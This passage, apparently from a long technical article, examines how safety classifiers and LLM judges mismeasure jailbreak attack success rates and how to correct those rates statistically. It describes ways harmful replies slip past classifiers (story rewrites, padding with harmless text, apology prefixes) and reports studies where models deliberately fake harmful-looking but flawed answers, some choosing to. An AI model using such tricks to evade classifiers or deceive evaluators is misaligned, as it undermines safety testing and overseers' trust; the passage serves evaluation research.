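| ShieldGemma 9B | 50 / 10 | 48 / 10 | 52 / 8 | 70 / 4 | 28 / 8 | 90 / 2 |

One verdict changes these percentages by two points, so only the larger changes mean much. Of the three styles, the story caused the most errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 unsafe replies in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. ShieldGemma's misses rose from 25 to 35. WildGuard's rose from 1 to 6, which could be chance. Llama Guard 3 instead flagged slightly more safe replies as unsafe.

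Rewriting the replies as stories would lower the measured attack success rate (ASR) by 16 percentage points with no change in harm. The HarmBench classifier flagged 55 of the 100 original replies (44 unsafe and 11 safe) but only 39 of the story versions (32 unsafe and 7 safe), although 50 replies were unsafe in each set. Many jailbreaks ask for the forbidden content inside a fictional scene, so this classifier probably makes them look less effective than they are.

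Adding harmless text had larger and less predictable effects. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on the original replies, labelled every reply safe. ShieldGemma missed 90% of the unsafe replies when harmless text surrounded them but only 28% when the text came afterwards, fewer than with no added text. The HarmBench classifier performed fairly well with shorter additions but missed 94% when the added text was much longer. Anyone able to influence what a target model writes could use such additions to get harmful text past a classifier, and a model that pads its answers could cause the same kind of errors by accident.

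### Near-chance accuracy on replies to real attacks

Rewritten replies are somewhat artificial. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 preprint that the machine-learning conference ICML also lists, tested four classifiers on replies that attacks had produced. The researchers ran five attacks on four target models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 3), using requests mostly from HarmBench. They then compared the classifiers' verdicts with human labels for 6,642 replies.

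In a controlled comparison of 2,746 replies, many of the classifiers performed about as well as guessing. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests, and as high as 58% on replies from the larger Gemma model. If a tester used this classifier to compare those two models, part of any difference in their ASRs would come from the difference in its accuracy on their replies. Accuracy also varied with the attack, the subject area and the individual request.

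A badly chosen threshold can produce low accuracy even when a classifier's scores are good. To rule this out, the researchers measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate (TPR) against the false positive rate (FPR) as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other. The area under it has a simple meaning. If $s_U$ is the score of a randomly chosen unsafe reply and $s_S$ is the score of a randomly chosen safe one, then

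$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_U > s_S) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_U = s_S)$$

A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. The earlier example had three unsafe and two safe replies, which make six unsafe-safe pairs. The unsafe reply scored higher in all six, so the AUROC was 1, even though a threshold of 0.50 classified one unsafe reply as safe. If safe reply D had scored 0.45 instead of 0.38, it would have scored higher than unsafe reply C, and the AUROC would have fallen to 5/6, or 0.83.

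JailJudge, a guard model built on Llama 2 7B, had AUROCs on Llama-3.1-8B's replies ranging from 0.64 for GCG, an attack that searches for text to add after the request, to 0.48 for a variant of GCG. At 0.48, the classifier scores safe replies about as highly as unsafe ones, so no threshold can usefully separate them.

These errors matter most for attacks that make many attempts. The best-of-N attack sends many variations of a request and succeeds if the classifier flags any of the replies. Suppose a target model never produces anything harmful and the classifier has an FPR of 5%. If the classifier's errors are independent, an attack that collects 50 replies per request would still be counted as successful on about 92% of requests, because at least one reply would be falsely flagged.

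The researchers corrected for false alarms by multiplying each ASR by the classifier's precision. Several attacks then looked much weaker, and in one comparison best-of-N went from the highest ASR to the lowest. The corrected rates could be too low, because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the unsafe replies that the classifier missed. Even so, the change in ranking is a serious reason for caution when comparing attacks by ASR.

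One way to reduce the effect of false positives is to collect several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If the classifier's precision is 30% and its errors are independent, there is a 30% chance that a single flagged reply is harmful, and an 83% chance that at least one of five is. Errors on the same request probably aren't independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

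Attacks like GCG improve a request step by step. Human ratings of the replies' harm stayed roughly flat as the attack progressed, and the replies didn't become easier to classify. The researchers think the steps mainly help the request get past the model's refusal and do little to improve the answer that follows.

### How far the coin-flip result reaches

The title's comparison to a coin toss applies only to replies that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, because people labelled no others. This filter removed most plain refusals, which are the easiest replies to classify. StrongREJECT had misclassified every harmless reply that remained, so the four classifiers were tested on the harmless replies they were most likely to misclassify too. The human labellers never saw the unsafe replies that StrongREJECT had missed.

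A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still do little better than chance on hard cases. Suppose a run produces 1,000 replies. Of these, 900 are refusals or other easy safe replies, and the classifier labels 98% of them correctly. The other 100 are hard cases, half of them unsafe, and it labels 55 correctly. Its overall accuracy is 93.7%, close to the 93.19% that Mazeika and colleagues reported for the HarmBench classifier.

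The classifier in this example would still give an inaccurate ASR. Suppose it flags 33 of the 50 unsafe replies, 28 of the 50 hard safe replies and 18 of the easy ones. The measured ASR is then 7.9%, while the true rate is 5%, and fewer than half of the flagged replies are unsafe. A classifier can therefore be 94% accurate over a whole run but close to chance on the disputed replies. Accuracy on the disputed replies should matter more to a tester who wants to know whether the flagged replies are real failures.

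*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested classifiers on a less selected group of 596 human-labelled replies from HarmBench's validation set. A dedicated safety classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a true positive rate of 0.974. If about half of the replies were unsafe, its accuracy was roughly 89%, and it made far more false alarms than misses. Three general chat models prompted to act as judges made the opposite error, finding only 6% to 65% of the unsafe replies.

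Gao's figures come from a single-author preprint and an old validation set. The low figures for LLM judges also don't hold for every judge and prompt. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-4o judges found between 67% and 85% of the replies that a person had labelled as successes. Still, Gao's result for the dedicated classifier is hard to reconcile with a general claim that classifiers perform at chance.

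Some numbers in the preprint of *A Coin Flip for Safety* are also inconsistent. Its counts of harmful and harmless labels don't match the percentages it gives for them, and it reports the classifiers' average accuracy before one selection step as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The abstract on ICML's site repeats the total of 6,642 labels, and no corrected version seems to be public. A mistake in the split between harmful and harmless labels would affect precision, and therefore the corrected ASRs. It would affect AUROC less, because AUROC doesn't depend on how many replies are in each group.

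The human labels are also uncertain, because people agree least about borderline replies, which make up most of this set. Some of the classifiers' apparent errors may therefore be disagreements over the definition of harm. The study still shows convincingly that a classifier can be highly accurate on a standard validation set but very inaccurate on the replies that determine the ASR.

### Apologies that come before a harmful answer

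Models usually apologise when they refuse, so a classifier can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this on 11 LLM judges with 4,606 replies about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. They added a sentence of apology and refusal to the start of each reply, then asked each judge whether the original or the new version was safer, or whether they were equally safe.

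The right answer was always a tie, because both versions contained the same harmful text. GPT-4 Turbo nonetheless had a net preference of 97% for the apologetic version, and GPT-4o had one of 83%. Command R Plus was almost unaffected by the apology, while the smaller Command R had a net preference of 49% for the version without it.

The paper's most quoted figure, a shift of up to 98%, comes from this test and overstates the effect in normal use. The researchers also ran a more realistic version, in which judges compared replies from two different models and every reply from one model included the apology. This raised that model's share of wins by at most 15 percentage points. In both tests, judges chose the safer of two replies, so neither test measures how often an apology would change an "unsafe" verdict to "safe". The effect on an ASR is probably in the same direction for most judges,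 but we can't estimate its size from these results.

Checking a judge against human labels may not reveal this weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if 80% of the safe replies in a validation set contain an apology, a judge can match the human labels by detecting apologies. It will then fail on a jailbroken model that apologises and answers anyway. In their results, the judges that best matched human labels weren't consistently the ones least affected by apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking a judge something more specific than whether a reply is safe, such as whether it contains misinformation, though they didn't test this.

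### Answers that only look harmful

Instructions that sound convincing but wouldn't work are also hard for a classifier to recognise. The model being tested sometimes makes up such instructions when it lacks the information to answer correctly. Some jailbreaks make this more likely because they reduce the model's general abilities as well as its tendency to refuse.

Models can also give useless answers deliberately. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, told more than 80 models to respond to ClearHarm's requests about weapons with answers that would sound harmful but contain deliberate flaws. In one example, Alibaba's QwQ-32B described how to make two chemicals that don't exist. After removing replies in which the model refused, the researchers scored the rest with eight judges. These are the average scores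 for two of the models, where 1 is the most harmful:

| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench prompt (GPT-5-mini) | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| StrongREJECT prompt (GPT-5-mini) | 0.975 | 0.951 |
| WildGuard | 0.955 | 0.991 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.894 | 0.945 |
| JailJudge | 0.879 | 0.900 |
| HarmScore | 0.805 | 0.836 |
| Llama Guard (original) | 0.773 | 0.780 |

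If the answers are as useless as the models were told to make them, nearly all of these verdicts are false alarms under a harm-based criterion. StrongREJECT and HarmScore do no better than the rest, although their developers designed them to separate useful answers from mere compliance. The original Llama Guard has the lowest scores, but the researchers attribute this to its tendency to miss harmful replies of every kind.

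Nobody tested whether the answers were harmless, and a flawed recipe could still contain some correct and useful steps. The researchers looked for indirect evidence. They gave models arithmetic problems with harmful themes, where anyone can check the answer, and told them to answer dishonestly. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside a model as it writes, to detect the dishonest answers. The probe's F1 score was 96% for QwQ-32B. The same probe flagged all of QwQ-32B's faked weapons answers as dishonest, and only 2.5% of its answers to ordinary questions. This is good evidence that the deception was deliberate, but it doesn't show that the answers were harmless.

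These models had been instructed to fake their answers. To see whether models would fake by choice, the researchers gave them an explicit choice between faking an answer, refusing and complying. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B chose to fake 19.4% of the time. The 4-billion-parameter model in the same family never did, and GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. Ordinary red-teaming tests don't offer this choice, so we don't know how many of the successes counted in published attack success rates are fakes.

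In another experiment, Panfilov and colleagues used a system message to instruct Qwen3-32B to fake harmful answers, then ran a version of GCG against it on 50 ClearHarm requests. The attack quickly produced replies that the HarmBench classifier scored as harmful, but the probe marked 96% of those replies as deceptive. A tester using only the classifier would have reported a very successful attack.

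Probes need access to the target model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. Another model could instead read the target's written reasoning, if that is available. GPT-5 did this about as well as the probe on the arithmetic problems. But the researchers found that probes fail completely on models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect what they are doing, and a model reading that reasoning would presumably be misled too.

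### Scores and prompts that testers can't take at face value

Some classifiers output a score that looks like a probability. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often replies are unsafe, so that about 90 of every 100 replies scored near 0.9 are unsafe. Calibration matters whenever a tester chooses a threshold or averages the scores. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared classifier scores with people's ratings of the replies' harmfulness and found no consistent relationship, so those scores can't be well calibrated.

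This result comes from the same filtered set of replies. Because the set includes only replies that already look harmful, the scores vary less, which weakens the correlation. The correlation would almost certainly be stronger on a full set of replies, with many plain refusals scoring near 0. However, that would do little to help a tester interpret a score of 0.7, because most refusals score well below that.

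The wording of the judge's instructions is another cause of error. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two instructions that differed only in wording. For example, they asked whether a statement was "factually correct" in one instruction and "accurate" in the other. Like Weng and colleagues, they corrected for the disagreement between identical runs.

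| Task | Form of the verdict | Extra disagreement caused by rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 5.7 percentage points |
| Which passage is more relevant | A or B | 3.4 |
| Which response is better | A or B | 4.5 |
| How coherent a summary is | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |

None of these tasks is about safety. The yes-or-no task is the closest to a binary safety verdict, and its figure is similar to the changes of up to 7.6% that Weng and colleagues found when they reworded safety policies. Judges ranged from 1.2 points for Gemma 4 31B to 14 points for Magistral Small on this task. The figure for ratings from 1 to 5 is much larger, which is a reason to be careful with judges that score harm on a scale. But coherence remained the least stable task even when the researchers reduced its ratings to two categories, so the longer scale explains only part of the difference.

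Only the results for truth and coherence passed the paper's test for a meaningful effect, which accounts for several judges coming from the same company. The researchers also had no independent check that each pair of instructions called for the same judgement, and they had already withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark in which one instruction reversed the meaning of yes and no. That mistake inflated the measured disagreement for every judge. A tester who rewrites a judge's prompt could easily make the same mistake and wouldn't be able to detect it from the ASR alone.

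Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also measured how much verdicts varied between identical runs at temperature 0. Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o changed 3.1% to 5.7% of their verdicts, while most of the other judges hardly changed any. The researchers recommend running the unstable judges several times and averaging the results.

### Why a panel helps less than its size suggests

Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation but not a classifier's systematic mistakes. A majority vote among several different classifiers should correct some of those. If three classifiers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single classifier. On very hard replies, voting helps little even when mistakes are independent, because three classifiers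 that are each right 55% of the time give a majority that is right only 57.5% of the time.

In practice, classifiers share many of their mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite work by Kohli on nine leading LLM judges from seven model families, whose errors overlapped so much that together they carried about as much information as two independent votes. Under the standard formula for correlated votes, $n$ judges with an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors are worth

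$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $n=9$ and $n_{\mathrm{eff}}=2$, this gives $\rho \approx 0.44$. At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.3 independent ones, so adding more judges of the same kind is a poor use of money.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests whether agreement within a panel is a sign that the panel is right. If $p$ is the share of classifiers that label a reply harmful, the paper's concordance score is

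$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Concordance is 1 when the verdicts are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly (a term with $p=0$ counts as zero). With four classifiers, a single differing verdict lowers it to 0.19. Concordance averaged over the replies to each of 100 requests didn't reliably predict accuracy. On several requests, the classifiers were almost unanimous and mostly wrong.

The researchers collected the hardest cases in a dataset called JudgeStressTest, which contains 971 replies on which at most one of the four classifiers matched the human label. To check that the difficulty wasn't specific to those classifiers, they held each one out in turn and tested it on replies that all the others had got wrong. Three of the classifiers were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on these replies. If the errors had been independent, the held-out classifier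 should have done about as well as usual.

That drop is strong evidence that the same replies are hard for all four classifiers. But it could partly reflect mistakes in the human labels, because when a person mislabels a reply, accurate classifiers will all appear to be wrong. Choosing replies on which nearly every classifier disagrees with the human label will also pick out such mistakes. JudgeStressTest would be more useful for testing new classifiers if a second group of people labelled it independently.

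A carefully chosen panel can still do better than most single judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built one from Command R Plus, which had been robust in most of their tests, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which agreed well with people and had opposite biases about the order of the replies. This panel was less sensitive to irrelevant wording than their other two panels, one made up of all the larger models and the other of all the smaller ones, though apologies still affected its judgments. It agreed with people about as well as the best single judge, or better. The researchers chose its members using the same tests on which they then evaluated it, so it might do less well on new replies.

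Testers can also use disagreement within a panel of classifiers to pick out the replies most worth having human labellers read. This saves a lot of work when most replies are obvious refusals. But labellers also need to check some of the unanimous verdicts, or the tester will never find the mistakes that all the classifiers share.

Testers can also avoid requests that produce hard-to-classify replies. ReliableBench, the other dataset from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, keeps the 41 of 100 requests on which the classifiers were most accurate. Their average accuracy was 70% on these requests, compared with 57% (or 53%) on the full set. Some of that improvement probably comes from using the same labels to choose the requests and measure accuracy, although replies to the chosen requests stayed easier to classify across different attacks and target models.

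At 70% accuracy, the classifier still mislabels three in ten of the filtered replies. The filtering that raised accuracy also removes some harms from the test because classifiers handle them badly, regardless of how dangerous those harms are. A model that is safe on the remaining 41 requests may fail on the 59 dropped ones, where an automatic test is least likely to detect the failure.

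## How verdicts become an attack success rate

Once the classifier has labelled every reply, the tester turns the labels into one rate. That rate depends on the classifier's errors and on the rule for counting an instruction that gets several replies. Chouldechova and colleagues handle both problems by treating the attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of the true probability that an attack succeeds, which statisticians call the estimand. That probability depends on which replies actually count as unsafe, which population of instructions the tester means to test, and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of tries.

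They argue that two ASRs are worth comparing only if their estimands are comparable and each ASR measures its estimand accurately. Their analogy is a medical trial that reports two-year survival for patients on a new drug and three-year survival for everyone else. The gap between those figures wouldn't show that the drug works, however many patients took part.

### What the classifier's errors do to the rate

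The first section gave the ASR to expect from a classifier with a given true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). If $\alpha$ is the true rate, caught unsafe replies contribute the first term and false alarms contribute the second. The formula also has a second form:

$$E(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha) = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\cdot\alpha$$

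The second form is a straight line with intercept FPR, so a model that never produces anything harmful still gets an ASR equal to the classifier's FPR. The slope is TPR − FPR, so the ASR multiplies real differences between models by that factor. With the TPR of 0.80 and FPR of 0.05 from the first section's example, a 10-percentage-point drop in the true rate of harmful responses lowers the ASR by 7.5 points.

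*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 20% in the same example. The ASR is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above. A model with a true rate of 2% would get an ASR of 6.5%, and one with a true rate of 60% would get 50%.

### Two equally unsafe models with different rates

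All of this assumes the classifier has the same error rates on every model. If it doesn't, two equally unsafe models can get different ASRs. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models have a true rate of 50% and the classifier is right 80% of the time on each. The TPRs and FPRs below follow from the accuracy and expected ASRs they state.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
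| True rate of unsafe replies | 50% | 50% |
| Classifier's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The classifier flags more of model B's replies of both kinds, so B looks 14 points less safe. With 1,000 replies from each model, this false gap would be more than six times its standard error, so it would be statistically significant.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite signs that this happens in practice. One research team noticed that both of its judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this mistake on other models. The same team's jailbreak had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a set of rules judged the replies. When ChatGPT judged them, the ranking reversed, with 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

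Comparisons between jailbreaks have the same weakness. A jailbreak that adds nonsense text to a request may cause more confused or invented replies, which some judges count as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's performance separately for each target model and, where it matters, for each jailbreak. The table shows that equal accuracy across them isn't enough for a fair comparison.

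### Working back to the true rate

A tester who knows the TPR and FPR can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. The denominator, TPR − FPR, is a measure of test quality called Youden's J. If it is zero, the classifier flags safe and unsafe replies at the same rate, and no correction can recover the true rate.

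*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a large gap between the TPR and the FPR. The program in the first section that labelled every reply safe was right 90% of the time, but its gap was zero.

Suppose a model gives unsafe replies 2% of the time, and the classifier has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. In 1,000 replies, it flags 18 of the 20 unsafe ones and 49 of the 980 safe ones. The measured ASR is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and only 27% of the flagged replies are unsafe. Correcting for the classifier's errors gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the true rate.

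The correction works that well only because the error rates are exact. If the tester had estimated the FPR as 0.07 instead of 0.05, the corrected rate would be −0.4%, which is impossible, so the tester would at least know that something was wrong. If the estimate had been 0.03, the corrected rate would be 4.3%, which looks plausible but is more than double the true rate.

### Multiplying by precision

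The simpler correction in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, multiplying the ASR by precision, gives the share of replies that are both flagged and truly unsafe:

$$\mathrm{ASR}\times\mathrm{precision} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha$$

In the example, this gives 1.8%, close to the true 2% because the classifier misses few unsafe replies. With a TPR of 0.50 it would give 1%. The product can still rank attacks correctly if the TPR is the same for all of them. But if two attacks both have a true rate of 20%, and the classifier catches 90% of the unsafe replies from one and 60% from the other, the product is 18% for the first and 12% for the second.

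This method can't give a negative result, and people only have to check flagged replies. But to get the true rate, the tester has to divide the result by the TPR, which means people also have to read some of the unflagged replies to see what the classifier missed.

The tester also has to measure precision on the same run they are correcting, because precision depends on the share of replies that are actually unsafe. The example classifier's precision is 27% when 2% of replies are unsafe and 95% when half are.

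### How many human labels a correction needs

An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the ASR accounts only for the uncertainty from a limited number of replies. For 67 flags in 1,000 replies, it runs from about 5.2% to 8.2%, which excludes the true rate of 2%. Lee and colleagues simulated this problem 10,000 times for each of 21 true rates, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30. The ordinary interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the errors cancelled out.

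They recommend an interval that also covers the uncertainty in the TPR and FPR, and it contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Their paper is about judges that mark answers correct or incorrect, but the algebra is the same for unsafe and safe. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

$$\frac{1}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}\left[\frac{\mathrm{ASR}(1-\mathrm{ASR})}{n}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}+\alpha^2\,\frac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}\right]$$

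Here $n$ is the number of replies in the test. The tester estimates the FPR and TPR from a separate calibration set labelled by people, with $m_0$ truly safe and $m_1$ truly unsafe replies. The 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

With 1,000 test replies and 100 hand-labelled replies of each kind, the model in the example has a corrected rate of 2%, plus or minus 5.3 percentage points. Nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the FPR. Running the classifier on more replies shrinks only the first term in the brackets, so the margin would still be 4.9 points with unlimited test replies. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* also describes this limit.

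Lee and colleagues say that about 200 human labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1 if the TPR is 0.90, the FPR is 0.30 and the observed rate is 0.30. This seems optimistic. The corrected rate is then zero, and the interval is short partly because they cut it off at zero. Even so, their formula gives an interval from 0 to about 0.13 with 200 labels split evenly between safe and unsafe responses. An interval narrower than 0.1 takes about 200 labels of each kind.

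Which replies people label also matters. Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot sample, then add labels where they reduce the uncertainty most. For a model that usually refuses, that means labelling mostly safe replies. In the 2% example, their rule gives about ten safe replies for every unsafe one.

### When to skip the correction

A tester who can pay for human labels could instead use them to measure the unsafe rate on a random sample of replies, without the classifier. Lee and colleagues worked out when each approach is more precise, assuming the same number of labels and unlimited classifier verdicts. If the classifier is equally accurate on safe and unsafe replies, the correction cannot beat direct labelling at any true unsafe rate unless the classifier is right more than about 85% of the time.

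Correcting the measured rate for the classifier's errors works best when the true rate is near 50%. For a classifier with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the correction is more efficient than hand-labelling a random sample of replies only if the true rate is between about 8% and 87%. Many current models have rates below 8% on plain requests. To measure a true rate of 2% to within 1 point, a tester would need to hand-label about 750 random replies. The correction would require more than 3,600 hand-labelled replies, even if the classifier also judged 10,000 replies in the test.

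Lee and colleagues also tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people choose the better of two models' answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat direct labelling, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Judging which answer is better is a different task from judging harm, so these results don't show whether safety classifiers are accurate enough.

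Testers don't have to choose between the two approaches, because a method called PPI++ combines them. It starts with the human-labelled rate in a sample from the run, then adjusts for how the classifier's flag rate in that sample differs from its rate in the whole run:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\mathrm{run}}-\hat{p}_{\mathrm{sample}})$$

$\bar{Y}$ is the share of the sample that people labelled unsafe, and each $\hat{p}$ is the share that the classifier flagged. The method chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the classifier is poor, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate is nearly the same as the one from human labels alone. In the 2% example, PPI++ would reduce the labels needed from about 750 to about 600. This saving is modest, but using the classifier should not make the estimate much worse.

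All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, but people disagree fairly often about whether a reply is harmful. A corrected ASR therefore estimates the rate those particular labellers would have found, and its interval doesn't account for disagreement among them.

### Reusing labels for another model

Because human labels are expensive, testers would like to measure the TPR and FPR once and use them for every target model. Lee and colleagues show that the inverted formula works even if the true rate differs between the hand-labelled replies and the test, provided the TPR and FPR stay the same. This is useful because hand-labelled sets often contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe replies, as HarmBench's does. PPI++ can't use such a set and needs labelled replies from the model under test.

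But the TPR and FPR often differ between models, and then the correction can make a comparison worse. Suppose a tester pools equal numbers of labelled replies from models A and B in the earlier example and gets a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. The corrected rates are 38% for A and 62% for B, so the correction has widened a false gap from 14 points to 23. If the tester used each model's own error rates, both corrected rates would be exactly 50%.

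Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Two LLM judges graded answers to exam questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 |
| Corrected, with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 |
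| PPI++, with labels from each model | +14.9 |

The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model first. The shared correction did too, and its interval of −49 to −19 points made that ranking look even more certain. PPI++ ranked the right model first but tripled its lead. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, since the gap between its TPR and FPR was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. The results were less extreme for mathematics, where the two models were practically tied but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

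Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates and the gap between TPR and FPR for each model, with confidence intervals. If the gap clearly differs between models, using the same error rates for all of them isn't defensible. Fiedler acknowledges that a similar gap doesn't prove that sharing error rates is safe. In the example, models A and B both have a gap of 0.60, but sharing still fails because the judge's FPR differs between them.

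### One reply or any of many

The formulas so far assume that each instruction gets one reply. Many attacks collect several and count the instruction as a success if the classifier flags any of them. If each of $K$ tries has an independent probability $p$ of getting a flag, the probability of at least one flag is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

This is a different estimand from the rate for single replies, and it rises with $K$ even if nothing about the model or the attack changes. As the earlier best-of-N example showed, false alarms alone can push it up. The table gives the share of instructions on which a model that always refuses would count as jailbroken, again assuming independent errors:

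| Tries per instruction | FPR 0.001 | FPR 0.01 | FPR 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 392 | 32% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

Real errors are probably not fully independent, because a model tends to refuse the same request in similar words. If the classifier gave all 100 refusals of a request the same verdict, an FPR of 0.01 would give a rate of 1% instead of 63%. The actual rate should fall between these, and a tester can measure it by running the classifier on repeated refusals.

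The correction also gets harder when any of 100 replies can count as a success. In the independent case, the false positive rate per instruction is 63%, so the gap between the true and false positive rates is at most 0.37, even if the classifier never misses an unsafe reply.

### The best of 392 replies

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two ways of counting. In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed Generation Exploitation, an attack that keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its next word. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for GCG.

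For GCG, they ran 500 search steps on each request and judged one reply to the final version. For their own attack, they took 8 replies from each of 49 settings, for 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge decided whether it was a success. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 tries, using versions of the request from different search steps.

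To see how much of the attack's success came from the settings, they repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests and took 49 replies at each setting. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the ASR for single replies stayed at about 0.2 for nearly all settings. The ASR rose with temperature (the randomness of the model's word choices) when one success among the 49 replies was enough. On the smaller 7B model, the single-reply ASR rose noticeably with temperature, so the settings may matter more there.

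The two rates can move separately because the average doesn't show how success varies between requests. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed at a low temperature and the other 80 never do, the ASR is 20% whether we count one reply or success in at least one of 49 replies. If every request succeeds a fifth of the time at a high temperature, the ASR is still 20% for one reply but almost 100% for at least one of 49. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this shift. At higher temperatures, success became less likely for many requests, but fewer requests had practically no chance of success.

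A tester therefore can't calculate the success rate for many tries from the average for one try. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own probability of success and assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For example, when the average is 20%, about 61% of requests succeed at least once in 49 tries if most requests almost always or almost never succeed (parameters 0.2 and 0.8), but about 98% do if most have probabilities near the average (parameters 2 and 8). Such a model also counts false alarms as successes, so an estimate for many tries includes many of them.

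### A baseline with the same number of tries

A new jailbreak tested with many tries should be compared with a baseline that gets the same number. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2024 study in which Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, counting a success if any of about 50 tries worked. The baseline was the plain request, tried once, and had an ASR of 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. The ASR was 0.83 when a request counted as a success if any of its 50 replies was judged unsafe. Repeating plain requests therefore did about as well as the best jailbreak in the original study, which had an ASR of 0.88, and better than most of the others, which had less than 0.6 on that model.

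The comparison is rough, because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from the original study. Their main text names the 7B version of Llama 2, but their appendix describes running these requests on the 13B version. Nobody checked the flagged replies by hand. At a temperature of 2.0 many replies are probably disjointed, and even if every reply were harmless, a judge with an FPR of 0.01 would flag at least one of 50 tries on 39% of requests. Some of the requests weren't really harmful. So the 0.83 shows that a baseline with one try is far too weak, but not that asking repeatedly is as dangerous as a good jailbreak.

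Researchers also differ on what counts as one attack when a method produces many jailbreak templates. Suppose five templates each work on two of ten requests, with no overlap. The best single template has an ASR of 20%, but if a request counts as a success when any template works on it, the ASR is 100%. Papers have called both figures "Top-1". Choosing the best template on the same requests used for the final score also biases that score upward. Among 50 templates that each truly work 20% of the time, the best one on 100 requests would score about 29% by luck.

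### FAR.AI's leaderboard

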